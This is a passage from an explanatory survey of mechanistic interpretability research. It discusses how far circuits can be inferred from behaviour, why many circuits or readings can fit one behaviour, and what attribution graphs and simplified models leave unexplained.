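where "spread" is the standard deviation. The measure is 0 if the difference between the inputs fully determines the logit, and close to 1 if it has no influence. It came to 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Someone who sees only the probabilities can't recover the logits themselves, but can recover the gaps between them. The pizza formula shrinks those gaps by the same factor, so the pattern should still be visible.

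A second measure, which requires access to the network's internals, agreed with the first. Zhong and colleagues calculated how each logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two vectors, so changing either one has the same effect. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect usually depends on which one changes. The similarity between the two responses was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

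This downward inference succeeds, but it establishes a family of algorithms rather than a circuit. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric weighted sum of the two numbers' sines and cosines contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). The signature therefore indicates that a network first adds the vectors, whichever neurons carry out the later steps. Zhong and colleagues even treat the output pattern, not the circuit, as the defining feature of the pizza algorithm.

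The inference also relied on knowing which other algorithms the network might be using. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers trained for the study arranged the numbers in circles, and identifying them required looking at the networks' vectors. The inference needed a close fit too, because the clock and pizza formulas are so similar. With one circle left in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits, but the clock formula still accounted for 75%.

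Knowledge of the architecture could have narrowed the options in advance. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can perform, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which an MLP computes easily. The pizza network's attention was fixed to weight every position equally, and the clock network was a standard transformer. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, they found a sharp transition from one algorithm to the other.

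### How much evidence a claim needs

*Same behavior, different mechanism*, a recent preprint by He and colleagues (not the He of the cash register example), develops this kind of reasoning into a theory of measurement. The theory covers which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish and how many trials that takes.

Let θ be a network's mechanism, the law that gives the probability of each next state given the current state. A claim has the form F(θ) > c, where F(θ) is a quantity that depends on the mechanism, such as the size of a circuit. An experimenter has a list of permitted actions, each of which consists of setting up a state, running the network and recording certain variables. In a purely behavioural experiment, the experimenter can set only the input and record only the output. A *certificate* is a rule for deciding when to stop and assert the claim. Its error level α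 is the highest probability of asserting the claim when it is false.

The main obstacle is a rival mechanism θ′ for which the claim is false but which produces almost the same data. He and colleagues define the information distance to the nearest such rival as

D*(θ) = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ].

Here Pₐ(θ) is the distribution of outcomes of action a under θ, and wₐ is the share of trials spent on that action. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence one trial gives for the true mechanism over the rival, measured as a log probability ratio. The inner step finds the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the outer step chooses the mix of actions that gives the most evidence against it.

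Two results follow for any experiment with a finite list of actions and outcomes, provided that every outcome is always possible and that the probabilities vary smoothly with the mechanism:

- If D* = 0, a certificate asserts the claim with a probability of at most α, however many trials the experimenter runs. It does so no more often than its permitted rate of false alarms.
- If D* > 0, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

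With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the second result gives a minimum of 3.0/0.01, or about 300 trials. If the nearest rival is ten times closer, the minimum is about 3,000. He and colleagues also prove that an experimenter with no prior knowledge of the mechanism can approach this minimum as α shrinks. At the usual α of 0.05, their tests of claims about circuits took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

The theory explains why the clock and pizza measure works on modular addition and why it is limited. Suppose the claim is that a network uses the clock algorithm. If the experimenter records only the network's answers, a pizza network that is always right yields the same data, so D* is 0. Recording the logits distinguishes the two. But the minimum in the formula is taken over every mechanism the experimenter has not already excluded, and someone could build a lookup table that reproduces the clock's logits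 exactly. If that table is included, D* is 0 again. To infer the mechanism from behaviour alone, the experimenter therefore needs an independent reason to exclude such alternatives, for example knowledge of the architecture or of what training tends to produce.

### Two networks that one kind of test can't separate

He and colleagues construct a pair of four-unit networks for which even the exact output probabilities don't help identify the circuit. The first is a recurrent network in which each unit reads the other three and is meant to switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule between 78% and 85% of the time. The second network is a chain in which the first unit switches on or off at random and each later unit correctly copies the one before it about 70% of the time.

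The experimenter sets unit 1, waits for two updates, and reads unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain. In both networks, the output matches the input with probability 0.578, whatever state the other units started in.

In the recurrent network, unit 1's starting state reaches the output by three routes and every other unit's by two. Only whether the number of routes is odd or even matters, so the other starting states cancel and unit 1's remains. He and colleagues account for noise by converting each unit's reliability p into a fidelity of 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for one that guesses. Multiplying the fidelities gives 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155 for the recurrent network, and they chose the chain's reliability so that its two copying steps also give 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155. The probability of a match is then (1 + 0.155)/2 = 0.578 in both.

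Yet the two are organised very differently, because every unit in the first network depends on the others, while nothing in the chain feeds back. He and colleagues measure this difference with *integrated information*, which is roughly how much of its power to constrain its own past and next states a system loses under the least damaging cut. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. The measure comes from a disputed theory of consciousness, but the example does not depend on that theory. For the claim that the first network is integrated, D* is 0 for anyone who can only set the input and read the output at this delay. Recording one unit midway through the process gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four.

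He and colleagues prove that every network of this type, with binary units that update together, has a feed-forward counterpart with the same input-output probabilities and no integration. The counterpart is larger, with n(T + 1) units for a network of n units observed after T updates. The match holds only at the chosen delay. If the experimenter reads the original pair after one update or three, and shifts the chain's output to match, the distributions differ. So the theorem shows only that a record of behaviour taken at one chosen delay can't distinguish the two, no matter how long the record is.

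### Equal accuracy, different circuits

In trained networks, He and colleagues measure the size of a circuit with interchange interventions, which replace the activations of a set of components with those from another input. An intervention succeeds if the network then gives the answer that fits the other input. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold, usually 90%.

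They first trained 30 small recurrent networks to determine whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Each network had six hidden units, so they could test every possible set of units exactly. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They did the same for indirect object identification in six models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. One is OpenAI's own model, and the other five share a training recipe and differ only in their random seed. The sets here can be much smaller than Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads because they only have to carry information about which name occurs twice, while the rest of the network runs as usual.

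| Model | Accuracy | Success rate of best pair of heads | Success rate of best three | Heads needed for 90% | Median interventions to certify this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 72,728 |
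| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 656 |

At a threshold of 90%, the models that differ only in seed all need two heads, but at 95%, seeds 49 and 343 need three. OpenAI's model needs three even at 90%, but its training differed in other ways, so the seed can't be the explanation. The difference among the seeds is also smaller than the head counts suggest. A pair that succeeds 90.7% of the time counts as a circuit at 90% but not at 95%, and in all five models the best pair consists of one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10. These results show that accuracy doesn't determine circuit size, but they leave open whether the full output probabilities do, because the comparison holds only accuracy roughly constant.

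The last column of the table shows the effect of D*. For claims that some set of heads exceeds a threshold τ by a gap of Δ, D* is approximately Δ²/(2τ(1 − τ)), so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. At a threshold of 90%, the minimum is about 290 interventions for a gap of four percentage points and about 5,200 for a gap of one point. The common practice of trying every candidate on a fixed batch of prompts and accepting any that passes is risky near the threshold, because a candidate may pass by luck. When claims were false by half a percentage point, this practice accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

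He and colleagues then tested larger language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Before running the real interventions, they searched for small sets of heads, ran a pilot study, and registered claims of the form "at most k heads suffice", each with a predicted range for the cost. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and the cost fell within the predicted range for 89% of them.

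Because He and colleagues registered a claim only if some set of heads had already passed the threshold in the pilot, the figure of 220 out of 223 doesn't mean that nearly all claims about circuits are true. The accuracy of the predicted costs is more impressive. Unlike the theorems, all these findings hold only for the models, prompts and thresholds tested, and for interventions that swap whole heads at the last position of the prompt.

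The certified claims also set only an upper limit on circuit size. One successful set of three heads shows that three are enough, but showing that two are too few requires testing every pair in the model. Ruling them out took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model, compared with as few as 32 for the easiest other claim. He and colleagues could determine the exact size at 90% in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For capital cities, three models from the same family answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger models each needed exactly three.

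## One behaviour with many circuits, one circuit with many readings

He and colleagues' certificates show that a particular set of three heads is enough for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, but not that it is the only such set. Researchers still tend to speak of "the" circuit for a task. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extend the term to explanations. An explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if exactly one candidate meets the standards that researchers use to accept explanations. This can fail in four ways:

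- Several circuits in one network each reproduce the behaviour.
- One circuit admits several interpretations of what its components compute.
- Several algorithms align with one network, or one algorithm aligns with it in several places.
- Different networks perform the same task differently.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to test every possible sub-network. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each sub-network with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

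They then looked for ways to read each of these circuits as a set of logic gates. A reading assigns each neuron's activations to 0 or 1 so that the neuron acts as a gate, such as AND or OR, on the values of the neurons that feed it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 readings in total, an average of 536 each, not counting those that merely swapped the labels 0 and 1.

A network with only two hidden neurons shows how the same activations can support two readings. Let the inputs be a and b, and let

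h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 0.5), y = 3h1 − 4h2.

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If h1 counts as 1 when it is at least 1, and h2 when it is at least 1.5, then h1 is OR and h2 is AND. The output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR. If the thresholds are instead 2 for h1 and 0.5 for h2, then h1 is AND and h2 is OR. The output is still "OR but not AND", so both readings fit every ordinary run.

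An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings of h1. In a run where only one input is 1, we replace h1 with its value from a run where both inputs are 1. Now h1 is 2, h2 is still 0.5, and y rises from 1 to 4. If h1 represents OR, its logical value is 1 in both runs, so the answer should still be 1, and it is if any output above 0.5 counts as 1. If h1 represents AND, its logical value changes from 0 to 1, so the answer should become 0, but it stays 1.

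But interventions don't always leave a single candidate. In another search of the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could stand for each algorithm's inner gates. They accepted an alignment only if its interchange intervention accuracy was perfect. They found 159 such alignments in total, with at least one for each algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't account for this result, because these alignments used the neurons directly, without any flexible recoding.

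As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. The researchers couldn't enumerate everything in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that were sufficient for their part of the task.

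These counts probably overstate how many explanations are serious rivals. A sub-network that computes XOR when the rest of the network is deleted may contribute little to the intact network's answer, and the test measures only outputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out. They doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss a quite different one.

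They also ask whether uniqueness is necessary. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network might likewise accept several explanations. This is reasonable for alignments that predict the same result for every intervention, but not for the two readings of h1 and h2, which predict different results when h1 changes.

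### Different circuits, same computation

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can extract several and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture weighted by frequency. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each model, for a total of 75.

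The extraction algorithm ACDC starts with the whole network and goes through its connections one at a time. It replaces the information a connection carries with information from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes.

In the largest model, circuits for rare and common words differed little more than circuits extracted from the same frequency band. Two circuits from different bands had on average 37% of their combined connections in common, compared with 38.5% for circuits from the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in just one. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with the band they came from. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others.

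Interchange interventions gave the same result. In the four larger models, replacing the activations at the final position with those from a prompt in another band made the model output that prompt's target at least 94% of the time. The success rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things.

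A negative result like this is only informative if the tests could have detected a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt: copy a token from the prompt, or answer from a memorised table. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this every time. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

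But whole circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rarer bands' circuits being larger. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, the pattern reversed in four of the five models. The evidence is therefore stronger that no band has its own mechanism than that any one of these circuits can replace any other.

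### Which neurons change the answer?

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looks at smaller units. It starts from a demonstration by the AI company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether removing others would have had the same effect.

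Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then preferred the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

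Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all. Changing the *Lion King* answer took as few as four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. The same neurons also changed the answer when the question was rephrased, but had much less effect on other questions.

The disjoint subsets are better explained by the neurons' effects roughly adding up than by redundancy. If either of two groups could sustain the answer "Scar" without the other, changing only one should leave the answer intact, but changing either subset changes it. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5 logits. With a lead of 2, any five neurons change the answer, and there are many ways to choose two separate sets of five. With a lead of 4, it takes nine, and two sets of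 nine must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. He found disjoint subsets in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 and in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one, though he chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. This is a pilot study, and its subsets all come from 12 neurons that he had already selected for their effects.

### The same task in three models

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which differ in training data or architecture but each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them for each token. Xu tested the models on indirect object identification and three other tasks. He grouped the attention heads by what they attend to, mean-ablated each group, and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads from the same layers.

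On indirect objects, all three models gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in at least 99.6% of prompts. The ablations changed how often the right name was the top prediction by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
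| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. Removing the name-mover heads, which copy the name in GPT-2 small, even improved Pythia's performance slightly. Xu concludes that researchers can reuse the procedure for finding a circuit, but not the circuit itself.

He claims more broadly that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share both the same most important type of head and a comparable effect size. This makes the models seem more different than they are, because two combinations with the same most important type of head still count as different if their effect sizes differ. Previous token heads mattered most in five of the 12 combinations. On the task of recalling which city a named person lives in, they mattered most in two of the three models, with effects of 32 and 38 points.

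Xu tested only one trained copy of each model, so some of the variation may come from the random seed. He also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 57% of his prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. He doesn't explain this discrepancy, which raises some doubt about his set-up.

### Variety that comes from the method

The three 2026 studies agree that a set of components can pass a causal test without being the only circuit for a behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the input to a single model and found one computation behind many circuits, while Xu compared separately trained models and thinks they work differently. Both conclusions can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about several. But some of the variety in all three studies comes from the researchers' methods.

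Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why extracted circuits differ. The extraction may be noisy, several different subgraphs may be sufficient, or the model itself may contain several independent pathways. They have direct evidence for the first two but not for the third. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC can delete whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. Slight differences between prompts can change which one it keeps. Of the connections that appeared in only one condition, just 1% appeared in all three extractions.

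The result also depends on the type of ablation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ablated with activations from corrupted prompts, connections specific to a band helped that band slightly more than others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, which they take as evidence that it was an artefact. But zero ablation also left the larger models near chance, where a difference would be hard to detect.

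Yavuz gives a clearer example. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, zeroing 12 neurons reduced the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The reduction also appeared on new questions, as expected of a real circuit for capitals. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zero ablation had removed a constant that the model relied on. There was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

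The result can also depend on which connections are kept and how success is measured. For the connections common to all five conditions in the largest Pythia model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher when every connection leaving the selected components was kept than when only those the algorithm selected were kept. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads hardly affected how often the model predicted the right name, but it cut the average logit difference between the names, the measure Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2 small, from 3.95 to 0.95.

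### Is this multiple realisation?

Fodor's argument depends on multiple realisation, which requires the realisers to differ in relevant ways. For example, a spring trap and a glue trap catch mice in different ways, but two spring traps that differ only in their screws catch them in the same way.

The 85 circuits in the XOR network are overlapping selections from one network, which carries out a single process on any given input, so they are not multiple realisers in this sense. If several of them operate side by side, the network has redundancy, like a body with two kidneys. The difference between the circuits for rare and common words is more like the difference between the two spring traps, because the tests found no difference in what the circuits compute.

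A single circuit fits many higher-level descriptions, which is the reverse of multiple realisation. This is also a problem for a reductionist who wants bridge laws, but here the problem is too many candidate laws.

Comparisons between separately trained networks are the most promising place to look for one behaviour produced by different circuits. The clock and pizza networks are a good case, because both get every sum right, though one multiplies and the other averages. Bechtel and Mundale's objection still applies, since the two networks no longer behave the same if the behaviour includes the logits. But "adds correctly" remains a legitimate kind for anyone who wants to explain correct addition, and the two networks realise it by different operations.

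Xu's results are weaker evidence. Ablation shows which heads an answer depends on, but not what they compute. All three models may find the duplicated name and suppress it, with backup heads compensating for different ablated heads in each model. The Pythia results partly support this. Ablating Pythia's name movers alone did no harm, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads made the model favour the wrong name.

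A convincing test of multiple realisation would specify in advance what counts as the same behaviour. It would then apply interventions for which the two proposed algorithms predict different results, and check that each network behaves as its own algorithm predicts. Bayat Makou and colleagues' transformers with two rules come close, but the rules lead to different answers, and multiple realisation requires different ways of reaching the same answer.

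### An objection to mechanistic explanation

Some AI safety researchers think that multiple realisability limits the whole causal-mechanistic programme. By this they mean the belief that one can break an AI system down into causal components and use them to reconstruct precise explanations of its behaviour. Their argument from self-repair goes as follows:

1. The programme attributes a behaviour to a component by intervening on the component and observing what changes.
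2. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a Chinchilla model, later layers made up for much of the loss.
3. So a network can realise the same behaviour through different pathways.
4. When another pathway takes over, the intervention no longer shows what the original component contributed.
5. Larger networks will probably have more of this flexibility. The problem is therefore a limit on the programme's usefulness for safety, and better techniques will not simply remove it.

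Step 3 is true only in a limited sense. The network realises the behaviour one way when intact and partly another way when damaged, but this doesn't show that it realises the behaviour in several ways in normal use. Step 4 is right about a simple ablation but not about interventions in general, since McGrath and colleagues discovered the compensation by intervening. Self-repair makes causal analysis harder, but causal analysis can still find the extra pathways.

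The objection is stronger when it concerns generalisation. If researchers explain a behaviour by naming certain attention heads, their explanation may not hold for another model, even if that model behaves the same way. More careful interventions on the first model won't solve this.

### Comparing whole families of implementations

A proposal by Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, suggests a reply. They accept that one interpretation can have many circuits and build this into their definition of sameness. An *implementation* of an interpretation is any circuit that the interpretation correctly describes under a permitted alignment map. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. To allow for approximate matches, they define

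distance between two interpretations = the furthest that any implementation of either one lies from the nearest implementation of the other.

On this view, circuits that implement the same algorithm belong to one family, and the interpretation describes what the family has in common. Finding a second circuit therefore doesn't refute the first explanation.

Sun and Toneva also devised a test of whether two models have the same interpretation that doesn't require anyone to know what the interpretation is:

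1. Make a variant of model A by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same.
2. Measure how closely a linear map can convert A's activations into the variant's and back, and do the same for A and model B.
3. Record whether the variant is closer to A than B is.
4. Repeat these steps with A and B exchanged, and carry out the whole procedure n times.

If s is the number of times the variant was closer, then

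congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models have the same interpretation, the variant should be closer in only about half of the 2n comparisons, so s is near n and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the score also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

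Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes identify indirect objects. Earlier studies had found one circuit across the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a much larger one. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they don't know why.

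They also prove a limit on what similar activations can show. Leaving out several error terms, it says that

distance between interpretations ≤ spread of the first family + spread of the second family + distance between the models' activations,

where a family's spread is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. If an interpretation is so vague that very different circuits implement it, its family has a large spread, and similar activations guarantee little. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is the extreme case. With no restriction on alignment maps, almost any circuit for the task counts as an implementation.

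This answers the objection well when the explanation is an algorithm. It doesn't support the claim that particular heads are responsible in every model, and it doesn't settle which of several interpretations of one model is correct. The test also depends on the kind of circuit discovery whose results are in doubt, because making variants of a trained model requires knowing which components lie outside its circuit. In the comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from earlier studies. The two families also differ in architecture and training data, which could explain some of the low congruity between them. A better test would use trained networks with nearly the same architecture and known differences in algorithm, such as the clock and pizza networks.

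## What a circuit leaves unexplained about behaviour

Researchers who have found a circuit usually want to use it to explain or predict what the network does. This upward inference, from circuit to behaviour, can leave an explanatory gap even when the circuit has passed every test so far. They may know that a component matters without knowing what it computes (its *role*). The circuit may reproduce only part of the behaviour (limited *coverage*), or describe the network only on inputs like those already tested (limited *range*). And the *labels* researchers give components may suggest more than the evidence supports.

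Closing one of these gaps doesn't close the others. Wang and colleagues worked out the roles of the 26 heads in their circuit in some detail, but the circuit matches GPT-2 small's answer on only 15% of the sentences the model gets wrong.

### From information to role

Finding a piece of information inside a network falls far short of understanding the mechanism that uses it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out the steps from one to the other and illustrate them with cases from neuroscience, where researchers met the same problems earlier.

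A system can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers can use activity across much of the human visual system to decode what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Networks can likewise encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require, so researchers have to intervene on a network to show that it uses them.

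Researchers may know that a component matters without knowing what it does. In zebra finches, briefly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the region recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing disrupts the circuits downstream, so its effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does. Ablation in a trained network resembles sudden silencing because the weights are fixed and the other components can't relearn. Self-repair can distort the result in the opposite direction. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating which operation a component is supposed to perform, then deriving which later quantities should change and which should stay the same when someone alters the component.

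The last step is to explain how parts with separate roles work together. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in the motor cortex of both hemispheres show activity that predicts the movement. One hemisphere might sustain this activity by itself, both might do so redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, the activity there changed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. This suggests that either hemisphere can maintain the activity and that the connection between them lets one restore it in the other, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

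An experiment on a language model comes close to meeting these standards. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They identified groups of internal units, which they labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". When they replaced the "Texas" activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

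These results support specific roles, because the proposed two-step mechanism predicts both what should change and what should stay the same. They don't show that the two steps are the whole mechanism, and Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass "Texas".

### How much of the behaviour?

The units in that experiment are not Claude's own neurons but parts of a trained substitute. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how the same team obtains them:

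1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from units of which only a few are active at a time. The team calls these units "features", though strictly they are vehicles. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million.
2. Run the original model on one prompt, hold its attention patterns fixed, and add back whatever the substitute gets wrong as error terms.
3. Calculate how much each active unit and each error term contributes to later units and to the output. The result is an *attribution graph*.
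4. Remove the parts with little influence, then group and name the remaining units by hand.

The error terms ensure that the substitute always gives the original model's output on the chosen prompt, so this match is not evidence that the graph is right. Without error terms, the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This test was hard because it used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, and because a single error anywhere in the computation can spoil the result.

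Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku give "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", judged by whether the researchers themselves felt they had understood something. They say that this share is hard to quantify and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour.

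Making a graph readable reduces its coverage further. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to its important nodes the graph accounts for. For one prompt that calls for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. The default settings produced a graph with 55 nodes, which scored 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The diagrams in the published case studies are simpler still. The authors deliberately don't measure the coverage of these diagrams, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as units that activate when a prompt is about arithmetic.

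Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they show what information attention heads carry from one position to another, but not why the heads attend to those positions. When GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John" by altering their queries. An attribution graph for the same sentence could trace "Mary" from the prompt to the output, but it would not explain why the name movers attend to "Mary", which is most of what needs explaining.

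Coverage also depends on how much of the output counts as the behaviour. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimate which part of a network, at a given size, best approximates the full model's output. They find that a small part, mostly in early layers, can reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A small circuit may therefore explain why a model prefers one word without explaining the probabilities it gives to thousands of others.

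### Accounts that fail on new inputs

A simplified model can match a network on every input researchers have tried and still diverge from it on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as completing computer code and handling strings of balanced brackets. They simplified the networks' internal representations by clustering them or reducing their dimensions, then tested the original and simplified versions on inputs that differed systematically from the training data. The simplified versions were consistently less faithful to the originals on these inputs than on familiar ones. Sometimes the original network generalised correctly where the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version generalised better.

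A made-up example with two neurons shows how both can happen. Let a and b be properties of the input, each either 1 or −1. The network's activations are (10a, b) and its output is b. In the training data, a and b always agree, so every activation lies on the line through the origin and (10, 1). Projecting the activations onto that line leaves them unchanged, so the simplified model matches the network perfectly on this data.

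For an input with a = 1 and b = −1, the activation is (10, −1) and its projection onto the line is about (9.8, 0.98), so the network outputs −1 and the simplified model outputs 0.98. If the right answer is b, the network generalises but the simplified model doesn't. If the right answer is a, the simplified model generalises and makes the network look more reliable than it is, which is the worse mistake for anyone assessing safety.

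*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows in a small trained network that how much activations vary along a direction is a poor guide to how much behaviour depends on it. The network had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Researchers often keep only the top principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. With two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

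Researchers also have to establish how widely the results of newer methods apply. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, since both the attention patterns and the error terms change from prompt to prompt. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and they suspect but can't guarantee that similar ones operate elsewhere. For example, they found that units for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" can be active before Claude begins the second line of a rhyming couplet. They found such units in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some of the units.

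The results for arithmetic are clearer about which inputs they cover. Ameisen and colleagues studied connections that don't depend on any one prompt, restricting them to units active on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They could interpret most of these connections. Without such a restriction, connections were often harder to interpret than those in single-prompt graphs.

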